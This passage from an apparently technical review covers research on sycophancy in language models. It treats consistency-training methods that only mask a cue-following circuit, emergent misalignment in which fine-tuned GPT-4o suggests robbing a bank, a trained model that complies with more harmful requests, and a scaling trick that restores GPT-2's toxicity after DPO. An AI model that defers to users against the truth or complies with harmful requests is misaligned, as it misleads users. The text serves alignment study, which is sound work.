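Here $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. If the cue has lowered the probability of (A) to 30%, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 90% cuts the loss to 0.11.

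In 2024, Chua and colleagues used BCT to train GPT-3.5 against one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. This difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points for the trained cue, and from 43 to 27 points on average across eight other kinds of cue. In a control model, which they trained on its own answers to prompts without cues, it fell only to 16 points for the trained cue and 38 for the others.

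Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, takes no account of the answer and matches hidden states instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\,\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{cued}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}}) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

The average covers all layers $l$ and all positions $t$ in the ending that both prompts share, which starts at "What" in the example. The original model's states stay fixed as targets.

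Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching to check that matching activations could work. When they copied hidden states from the clean prompt into the cued run of Gemma 2 2B at every layer and prompt position, the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching one layer raised the figure only to 65%. Even perfect matching over the prompt leaves some errors, partly because the model can still attend to the cue while generating its reply.

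The earlier toy model shows how the two losses differ. Suppose $h_2$ is 0 when the user gives no opinion. For a false claim that the user endorses, the cued state is (−1, 1) and the clean state is (−1, 0). ACT's loss on this pair is 1, and it reaches zero only when $h_2$ does. ACT therefore pushes the toy model towards the encoding fix, which leaves the output layer's weight of 2 on the user's opinion unchanged, whereas any change that produces the right answer satisfies BCT. ACT constrains the hidden states much more tightly, but its loss doesn't penalise components that would act on a cue if one reached them.

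Two later methods apply the same idea at other points:

- **Attention matching (AttCT)** comes from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. For each attention head, it compares how the head spreads its attention over the shared text with and without the cue, and penalises the difference.
- **Rate matching (RMCT)** comes from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the cued answer equally often with and without the cue.

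If $p_{\mathrm{cued}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{clean}}$ are these two rates, and $T$ is 1 for a response that gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise, the reward in rate matching is

$$r = -(p_{\mathrm{cued}} - p_{\mathrm{clean}})(T - p_{\mathrm{cued}}).$$

With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21, and a response that doesn't follow it gets +0.14. The reward doesn't constrain the rest of the response. Imran and colleagues wanted this because BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that it still follows.

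### Similar gains, different changes inside

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on five models. They used DPO as a baseline, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which the model did not adopt the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO |
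|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

ACT did slightly better than BCT on three models and slightly worse on two. The researchers had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to beat BCT clearly, because its loss acts more directly on the model's computation.

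The two methods nevertheless changed the hidden states differently. During training on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for paired prompts moved further apart under BCT and closer together under ACT. Training with ACT also barely reduced the BCT loss. Irpan and colleagues took this as evidence that the methods learn "mechanistically different solutions". At the least, training on outputs changed the hidden states. But they plotted the distance between the trained model's cued states and the *original* model's clean states, so general drift in the weights could account for some of the increase under BCT.

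Gautam and colleagues compared the directions in which the methods shifted Gemma-3-4B's hidden states. For each method, they averaged the shift between the original and trained models over 300 questions that contained a wrong suggestion. ACT, AttCT and a related method that matches the states inside the model's feed-forward layers shifted the hidden states in similar directions. Their cosine similarity at layer 13 was about 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposed to theirs deeper in the model.

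They also showed that these shifts affect the model's answers. They copied a single middle-layer state from a model trained on its activations into the original model, using questions where the original had adopted the wrong suggestion and the trained model had not. This recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Blocking the shift at any middle layer removed nearly all of its steering effect for every method, including BCT, so a method that trains only on outputs can still act through the middle layers.

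The contrast in directions is weaker evidence because BCT hardly worked on Gemma-3-4B, and the direction of a failed fix may not resemble that of a successful one. In the same study, the model's extra tendency to choose the suggested option on MMLU was 0.520 before either fix, 0.524 after BCT, and 0.001 after ACT.

### The cue circuit after training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct in 239 cases. They chose each method's learning rate by testing several. For BCT on Gemma, they chose a rate of 100 times the one in Gautam and colleagues' published settings for Gemma-3-4B. The lower rate may explain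 why BCT did so little on that model.

They also wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. The written predictions make it easier to tell planned tests from patterns they noticed later, which they label as exploratory.

Their main measure is how often a wrong cue makes a model switch to the cued option on questions it answers correctly without a cue. The "other cues" are five kinds absent from training, such as a planted earlier answer or worked examples with wrong labels.

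| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Training on activations had no general advantage over training on outputs. ACT and AttCT beat BCT on Llama but did worse than BCT on Gemma with the trained cue. RMCT, which uses only the final answers, did best everywhere, but some of its lead on Gemma is an artefact of a preference for the answer D. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model that favours one letter will follow fewer cues to the others.

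To see what had changed inside the models, Gupta and colleagues used a circuit they had found before consistency training. The circuit forms during pretraining and consists of seven attention heads in Gemma and three in Llama. Its "reader" heads attend from the answer position to the cued letter, and its "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect to the answer.

For each trained model, they collected the questions on which a cue still led it to the wrong answer. They then replaced the circuit heads' activations at the answer position with those from the same prompt without the cue, and counted how often this restored the right answer.

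| | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT | Best set of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82% | 84% | 84% | 86% | 91% | 12% |
| Llama | 65% | 60% | 68% | 69% | 81% | 7% |

Resetting these heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, about the same share as in the original models. This is good evidence that the circuit survived all four methods, because if training had dismantled it, the errors would have had some other source and resetting the heads would have corrected few of them.

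The test provides less evidence about the prompts on which the fix works, because it covers only the failures, and most of these involve kinds of cue absent from training. On the trained cue alone, resetting the circuit corrected 88% to 97% of the remaining errors in Gemma and 72% to 85% in Llama. The Llama figures are based on few errors, only five for RMCT.

### Locating the fix by swapping layers

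A layer swap examines the successes. Gupta and colleagues divided each model's layers into four blocks and copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block at a time. They used questions on which the original model always follows the cue. If $h$ is the share on which a model still does so, the part of the fix that a block reproduces is

$$\frac{1 - h_{\mathrm{mixed}}}{1 - h_{\mathrm{trained}}}.$$

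For example, if the trained model follows the cue on 20% of these questions and the mixed model on 44%, the block reproduces 70% of the fix (0.56/0.80). The blocks' shares can add up to more than 100% because two blocks may each be enough to repair the same answer.

| | Earliest layers | Layers just before the circuit | Circuit layers | Layers after the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |
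| Gemma, ACT | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama, BCT | 71% | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama, ACT | 73% | 70% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama, AttCT | 72% | 70% | 14% | 7% |

The fix is therefore mainly in the layers before the circuit, most clearly for ACT and AttCT. One likely reason is that their losses average over all layers, so a correction in an early layer reduces the loss at every later layer. The test doesn't show where RMCT's fix is, because RMCT also changed weights outside the attention layers.

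A fix can also be made in the upper layers. When Irpan and colleagues let ACT change only the upper half of Gemma 2 2B, the model avoided the wrong suggestion 60% of the time, compared with 64% when ACT could change every layer and 49% with no training.

Attention in Gemma's reader heads also fits this account, though less closely. On questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, these heads' attention to the cue fell by about a fifth. On questions where the cue still worked, it fell by 2% or less. Gupta and colleagues had predicted an overall fall of at least 30%, but it was only 11% to 14%. The evidence is also correlational, so the drop in attention may not have caused the fixes.

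The reset and the layer swap suggest that consistency training weakens the signal that reaches the circuit but leaves the circuit able to respond. In the toy model, this is like shrinking $h_2$ from 1 to 0.3 for familiar cues while keeping the output layer's weight of 2. A false claim that the user endorses then scores −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so the model rejects it, but a cue that gets through at full strength still raises the score to +1. The disposition to defer therefore persists, as the masking view predicts, but it is hidden mostly by an upstream change rather than by a late signal that cancels the old one. Neither ACT, which trains directly on hidden states, nor BCT, which trains on outputs, removed the circuit.

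This can be consistent with the earlier finding that BCT and ACT move hidden states in different directions, because two different shifts can weaken the input to the same few heads.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. Both models are small, and they answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. All the training used LoRA, and for three of the methods it changed only attention weights, so full fine-tuning might reach the circuit itself. The Llama results for the reset and the layer swap come from a single training run per method. Other kinds of sycophancy may work differently. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that one mode of sycophancy depended on identifiable attention heads, while two others relied on more distributed mechanisms, which can't be checked by resetting a few heads.

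### Correct cues lose influence too

A model should still accept help from users who are right. Earlier evaluations of these four methods tested only wrong cues, so they couldn't show whether the trained models do this. Gupta and colleagues took questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong without a cue, then added a cue that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer before and after training.

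| | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The only possible exception is Gemma after RMCT, which seldom followed cues but, when it did, favoured correct ones more strongly than before.

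The losses explain most of this. A model can always minimise them by ignoring the cue, and four fifths of the training cues were wrong. Even when the cue was right, the target was the model's own answer without it. Gemma's own answer disagreed with the correct cue on 144 of 239 questions, so on those questions BCT trained it to reject a correct suggestion and repeat its own mistake.

A bare "I believe it's C" looks the same whether or not C is right, so a model can treat the two cases differently only if it has some knowledge of the answer. The original models had a little, since they followed correct cues slightly more often than wrong ones, but they could never have been fully selective on these questions. It would therefore be harsh to call the lack of selectivity a failure of judgement, but it still hurts users. After ACT, when a user correctly told Llama the answer to a question it would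 otherwise have missed, Llama gave that answer 18% of the time, down from 66%.

Larger models can also lose useful deference. As Gupta and colleagues note, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they pruned the weights that supported sycophancy.

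### Changing the targets

If the fix is indiscriminate because its targets take no account of whether the cue is right, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds with BCT. Bayes-BCT treats the cue as a witness who is right with probability $r$. It samples each target answer $a$ in proportion to

$$p_0(a \mid q)\,L(a), \qquad L(a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a, \\ \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

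where $p_0(a \mid q)$ is the original model's probability for $a$ on question $q$ without the cue, and $K$ is the number of options. Take four options, a cue for B, and $r = 0.8$. If the model gave 50% to A, 30% to B and 10% to each of the others, the target is B about 84% of the time. If it gave 97% to A and 1% to each of the others, the target is B only 11% of the time. The data therefore teach the model to yield when it is unsure and to hold firm when it is confident.

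Gold-gated BCT uses an answer key. It keeps the model's own answer when that answer is right, corrects it when the model is wrong and the cue is right, and drops all other examples.

Before running these variants on Llama, Gupta and colleagues defined a selective fix as one that reduces how often the model follows wrong cues by at least 5 points, and how often it follows correct cues by no more than half as much. The table gives the results for Gemma, averaged over different wordings and positions of the cue.

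| Version of BCT | Drop for wrong cues | Drop for correct cues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 points | 38.4 points | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, $r = 0.8$ | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |
| Cue in varied positions | 53.4 | 66.8 | 1.25 |
| Loss on the response only | 56.5 | 65.2 | 1.15 |
| No cue in training (control) | 16.2 | 16.9 | 1.05 |

A selective fix needs a ratio of 0.5 or less, and none came close. The new targets mostly weakened the whole fix. But gold-gated BCT was slightly selective on the matched questions described above, where Gemma still followed 21% of correct cues and 11% of wrong ones. On Llama, neither set of targets clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues.

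The control, which trained Gemma on its own answers with no cue in the prompt, achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue in the main test. Much of what looks like learning to resist a cue may therefore come from fine-tuning on the model's own answers. On Llama, however, the same control made the model follow cues more.

Rewarding correct answers directly may be more promising. Gupta and colleagues point to reinforcement learning in which the cue is right half the time and only correct answers are rewarded. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right.

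Consistency training can also generalise too broadly across tasks. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma-3-27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. This worked, but the model also complied with more harmful requests, up from 49% to 87%. It seems to have learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

### A fix tied to the cue's position

All the training prompts in the main comparison put the cue before the question. Gupta and colleagues then moved the same cues to other places and measured what share of the original model's cue-following each method removed there. A negative figure means the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original model did.

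| | Before the question (trained) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

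The two methods that train on internal states depended heavily on where the cue appeared. They removed over 90% of cue following when the cue was in the trained position, but less than 10% when it was at the end of the prompt. Only RMCT on Llama still worked well when the cue moved. Gemma's preference for option D inflates its RMCT figures, and a stricter count that corrects for this reduces them to 18% with the cue after the options and 10% with it at the end.

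Cues near the end of a prompt influence the original model more, so Gupta and colleagues also compared only cues that it had followed at similar rates. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. New wordings of the cue made little difference as long as the cue came before the options.

A masked tendency should behave this way, because the suppression can miss a familiar sentence in an unfamiliar place, and the underlying circuit still responds to it. For ACT, the reason may be that the cue comes after the question. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a cue at the end can't change the hidden states over the question, which are the states ACT trained the model to protect.

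The dependence on position comes partly from the experiment's design. Chua and colleagues' original recipe varied where the cue appeared, but Gupta and colleagues fixed it at the front so that ACT's loss would cover the whole question. When Gupta and colleagues trained BCT with cues in all four positions, the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. But Llama's reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and correct cues lost even more influence than under standard BCT, so the more varied data did not make the suppression more selective between correct and incorrect cues.

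### When the model is already sycophantic

Because consistency training copies a model's behaviour on clean prompts, its effect depends on that behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a fault in order to study it. They made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers as well.

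Both BCT and ACT made these models more sycophantic on average. ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised sycophancy by 10.0 points, but this increase could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs. Both methods worked much better on models trained to exploit loopholes in their tasks, where ACT reduced the behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

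Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary chat models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's model organisms were so sycophantic that even their answers to clean prompts often showed it, and consistency training then reinforced the behavior. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In their example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no user opinion to agree with. Africa and Mani describe the sycophantic replies as following a rigid template, so the models may have learned to open with praise and confirmation whatever the prompt.

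Across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in organisms built from base versions of Llama 3.1, but hardly changed in those built from the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before applying consistency training, and to test for it again afterwards.

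## Whether training data moves the directions that steer behaviour

Consistency training left the cue-following heads able to respond, but training data could also change a model internally by shifting its hidden states along a direction that can steer its behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* recounts that work on "persona vectors" in 2025 automated the difference-of-means method so that researchers could monitor and adjust sycophancy at scale. Some of the clearest evidence that training data cause such shifts comes from experiments that made models worse.

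### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had the model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. After fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers had no such effect.

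To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where most of the activations $a_j$ are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They then compared each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and picked 1,000 candidates whose activation had risen. Adding each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o showed which ones caused misbehaviour, and the researchers kept the ten strongest. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

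Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten latents the toxic persona latent. It activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on prompts in chat data that tell a model to play a character who ignores its rules. The increase in its activation was enough to separate every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

The dictionary came from pretraining text, so the toxic persona was probably in the model before fine-tuning, and the bad advice amplified it. Wang and colleagues suggest that amplifying a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss because it makes the training answers more probable, and that this also strengthens the character's other habits. Moving an existing direction may be the easiest way to reduce a loss on outputs.

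A model's internals can also change before its outputs do. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a training set of fixed size, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the examples were incorrect health advice or 75% were insecure code. The toxic persona latent was already clearly more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

However, one direction doesn't explain all the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did. Wang and colleagues also point out that their setting was easy because they already knew the fault, could measure it, and compared models that differed only by a brief round of fine-tuning. The internal effects of a fix for sycophancy might be harder to detect.

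In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. They then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. So the subject of a text is not enough to predict how training on it will change a model.

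Measuring average shifts along single directions can also miss part of the change. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also weakens a model's ability to keep different personas apart. A model trained on insecure code had fewer effective directions than the original model or one trained on secure code, especially in the final layers.

### What good data changes back

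Further training on good data quickly reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues took the version trained on insecure code and trained it further, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned when the new data was secure code, and 0.5% when it was correct health advice. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

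Of the two repaired models, the one trained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain may reverse the earlier training more effectively, while data from another domain mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading.

These figures describe the models' answers, so they don't show whether good data weakens the toxic persona internally or strengthens something that opposes it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some latents were less active in misaligned models than in the original, and that re-activating several of them restored good behaviour. This makes the second possibility plausible.

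Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its toxic activation is greater than its helpful one. Training on bad data raises the toxic activation from 0.2 to 1.0 and lowers the helpful one from 1.0 to 0.4. One repair lowers the toxic activation to 0.2 and leaves the helpful one at 0.4. Another leaves the toxic activation at 1.0 and raises the helpful one to 1.2. Both repaired models behave well, with the helpful activation 0.2 above the toxic one, but only the first repair returns the toxic activation to its original level. To tell the two repairs apart, researchers would have to track both sets of latents through the repair.

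### Toxic vectors that stayed in place

An older experiment on toxic language shows in more detail how a model can keep an unwanted component and rarely use it. Lee and colleagues studied the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which hidden states $x$ trigger a unit, and the unit then adds the value vector $v_i$. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on labelled internet comments and selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer cut GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

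DPO cut the toxicity score to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Instead, the hidden states shifted to bypass these vectors, and much of that shift came from units that are normally inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives such units a slightly negative output, so small changes to their value vectors together shifted the hidden states in the direction opposite to those changes.

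To undo the alignment, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text. They describe the scaling as enlarging the regions that trigger toxicity, but in the formula above, multiplying a key by ten changes only the size of $x \cdot k_i$, not its sign. A trigger value that DPO had reduced from 2 to 0.1 would rise to 1, but a value of −0.1 would become −1. The result suggests that DPO had left some of the toxic units active, but more weakly than before.

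Lee and colleagues' account is probably incomplete, as the later four-model study argued. It is also harder to apply to sycophancy, because toxic language has a recognisable vocabulary that a single value vector can promote, while agreeing with a false claim can involve almost any word, depending on what the user said.

### Do base models already defer?

Better alignment data might prevent sycophancy if alignment training adds it, but if pretraining creates it, later training has to counteract a tendency the model already has.

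*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. It used multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier answer by the model. The table shows the number of cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cued wrong answer with it.

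| Model | Switches, base version | Switches, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models hardly ever switched. Qwen may be different because its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, although the study could not test this.

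For each cue, Gupta and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction between the cases in which a tuned model switched and those in which it resisted. The directions predicted switching on datasets they had not been computed from, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 per model. Subtracting them while the models ran restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had made a model abandon it, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The strength of the subtraction was chosen to preserve at least 90% of the answers on which the models had resisted. The directions therefore affect behaviour, but subtracting them left most of the cue-following in place.

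The base models switched too rarely for Gupta and colleagues to derive directions from those switches. They instead tested whether the base models' hidden states distinguished the questions on which the tuned model had switched from those on which it had resisted. Some of these questions may be harder than others, so they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted the result. In the four base models that rarely switched, the remaining signal was only 0.01 to 0.09 in AUROC. The base directions were also nearly perpendicular to the tuned ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning amplifies the direction three- to fivefold and reorients it.

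That multiple is probably too high for sycophancy, because it compares the tuned models' improvement over a random direction with the base models' improvement over the same questions without a cue. For a user's suggested answer, the cue closest to sycophancy, the average AUROC was 0.83 in the tuned models and 0.70 in the base models, or 0.33 and 0.20 above chance. The labels also came from the tuned models, which puts the base models at a disadvantage.

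OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, and most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The share of correct answers that became wrong when cues were added rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The steering directions after SFT were already close to those in the final model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83.

### How prompt format changes the answer

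By October, evidence suggested that cue-following began before alignment. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the attention heads that cause it. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes that cues had caused, across four kinds of cue. They then copied the base model's query and output weights for the most important heads into the tuned model. The tuned model followed cues about as often as before, so alignment's changes to those weights did not explain its cue-following.

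Prompt format can partly explain why the two studies disagree. Chat models read text in a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns. When *Many Biases, One Circuit* tested base models in this template, four of six answered almost no questions correctly, so there were few right answers for a cue to change. In plain text they answered more sensibly and often followed cues. Alignment appeared to increase cue-following in four models when the base and aligned versions both used the chat template, but in three of these the increase vanished or reversed when both used plain text.

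The July study gave the base models the same prompts as the tuned models, presumably including the chat template, so its raw counts could be affected by this problem. Its rates for OLMo-2 are more robust because they cover only questions the model could answer. But the October study found a much smaller increase for OLMo-2 in plain text, from 33% to 43%, although its questions and cues differed slightly.

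Very little tuning makes a base model follow cues in chat format. About 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of following cues to at least that of a version trained on 939,000 examples. Tuning on 200 coding examples had about the same effect. Putting eight generic dialogue turns before the question, without any training, raised the rate from 22% to 69% on questions where an aligned model gave in. The same eight texts without chat roles did not increase the cue's effect. Removing sycophantic examples from the assistant data may therefore not be enough to prevent this behaviour.

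Adding a single direction to the base model could also reproduce the effect. The researchers calculated this direction by subtracting the base model's average hidden state at one early layer from that of the SFT model. With the direction added, the base model gave the cued answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model. Training may have shifted the model more towards "act as an assistant" than towards "defer to the user". The comparison somewhat overstates the direction's effect, because the steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without cues, compared with 79% for the SFT model, and a model is easier to sway on questions it can't answer correctly.

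The final reinforcement learning stage also increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. In one model of each family, the researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. For suggested answers, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of cue-following. These layers lie just below the heads that read the cue, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened cue-following upstream of the circuit, much as consistency training weakened it there. Outside multiple choice, the circuit contributes only modestly to sycophancy.

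### Following sycophancy through training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, complicate the format explanation. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages in both formats and found that the chat template neither created nor removed the behaviour. This may be because they always started the model's reply with "Answer:", which may have helped base models respond sensibly in either format.

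They also used a finer measure than the share of switched answers. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ the suggested one, the push of a suggestion $s$ is

$$\mathrm{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_s$ are the model's probabilities without and with the suggestion. If a suggestion changes the probabilities of $a$ and $x$ from 80% and 10% to 50% and 40%, the push is about 1.9 and the model keeps its answer. The same push would flip a model that started at 55% and 35%.

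Every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and gave their sources much the same relative weight as its tuned versions did. In ten comparisons between sources, such as a professor and an unreliable stranger, the same source had more influence on the base and final models in 196 of 200 cases. Tuning multiplied the margin by which models favoured their own answers by two to twenty, so they switched less often even when a suggestion pushed them just as strongly towards another answer. Not all of this push is deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

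Giving in during a conversation developed differently over training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base version, and the final models abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence. The behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2, so the effect depends on the training recipe as well as the stage.

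*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tracked three other measures through training: how often a model drops a correct answer under pushback, how often it shares the user's opinions, and how much it flatters or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Measure | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
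|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
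| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine cases. OLMo 3's opinion score was among the exceptions, rising by 11.7 points in the final reinforcement learning stage.

The base models' high pushback scores seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' findings, possibly because the two studies applied different pressure. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason. A base model may follow an argument in its prompt without tending to give in to simple disapproval.

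Yang and colleagues also scored the training data themselves. They derived a sycophancy direction $\hat v$ from opinion questions, checked that it could steer each final model, and passed samples of training text through the model. Each example's score was

$$s = (\bar a - \mu) \cdot \hat v,$$

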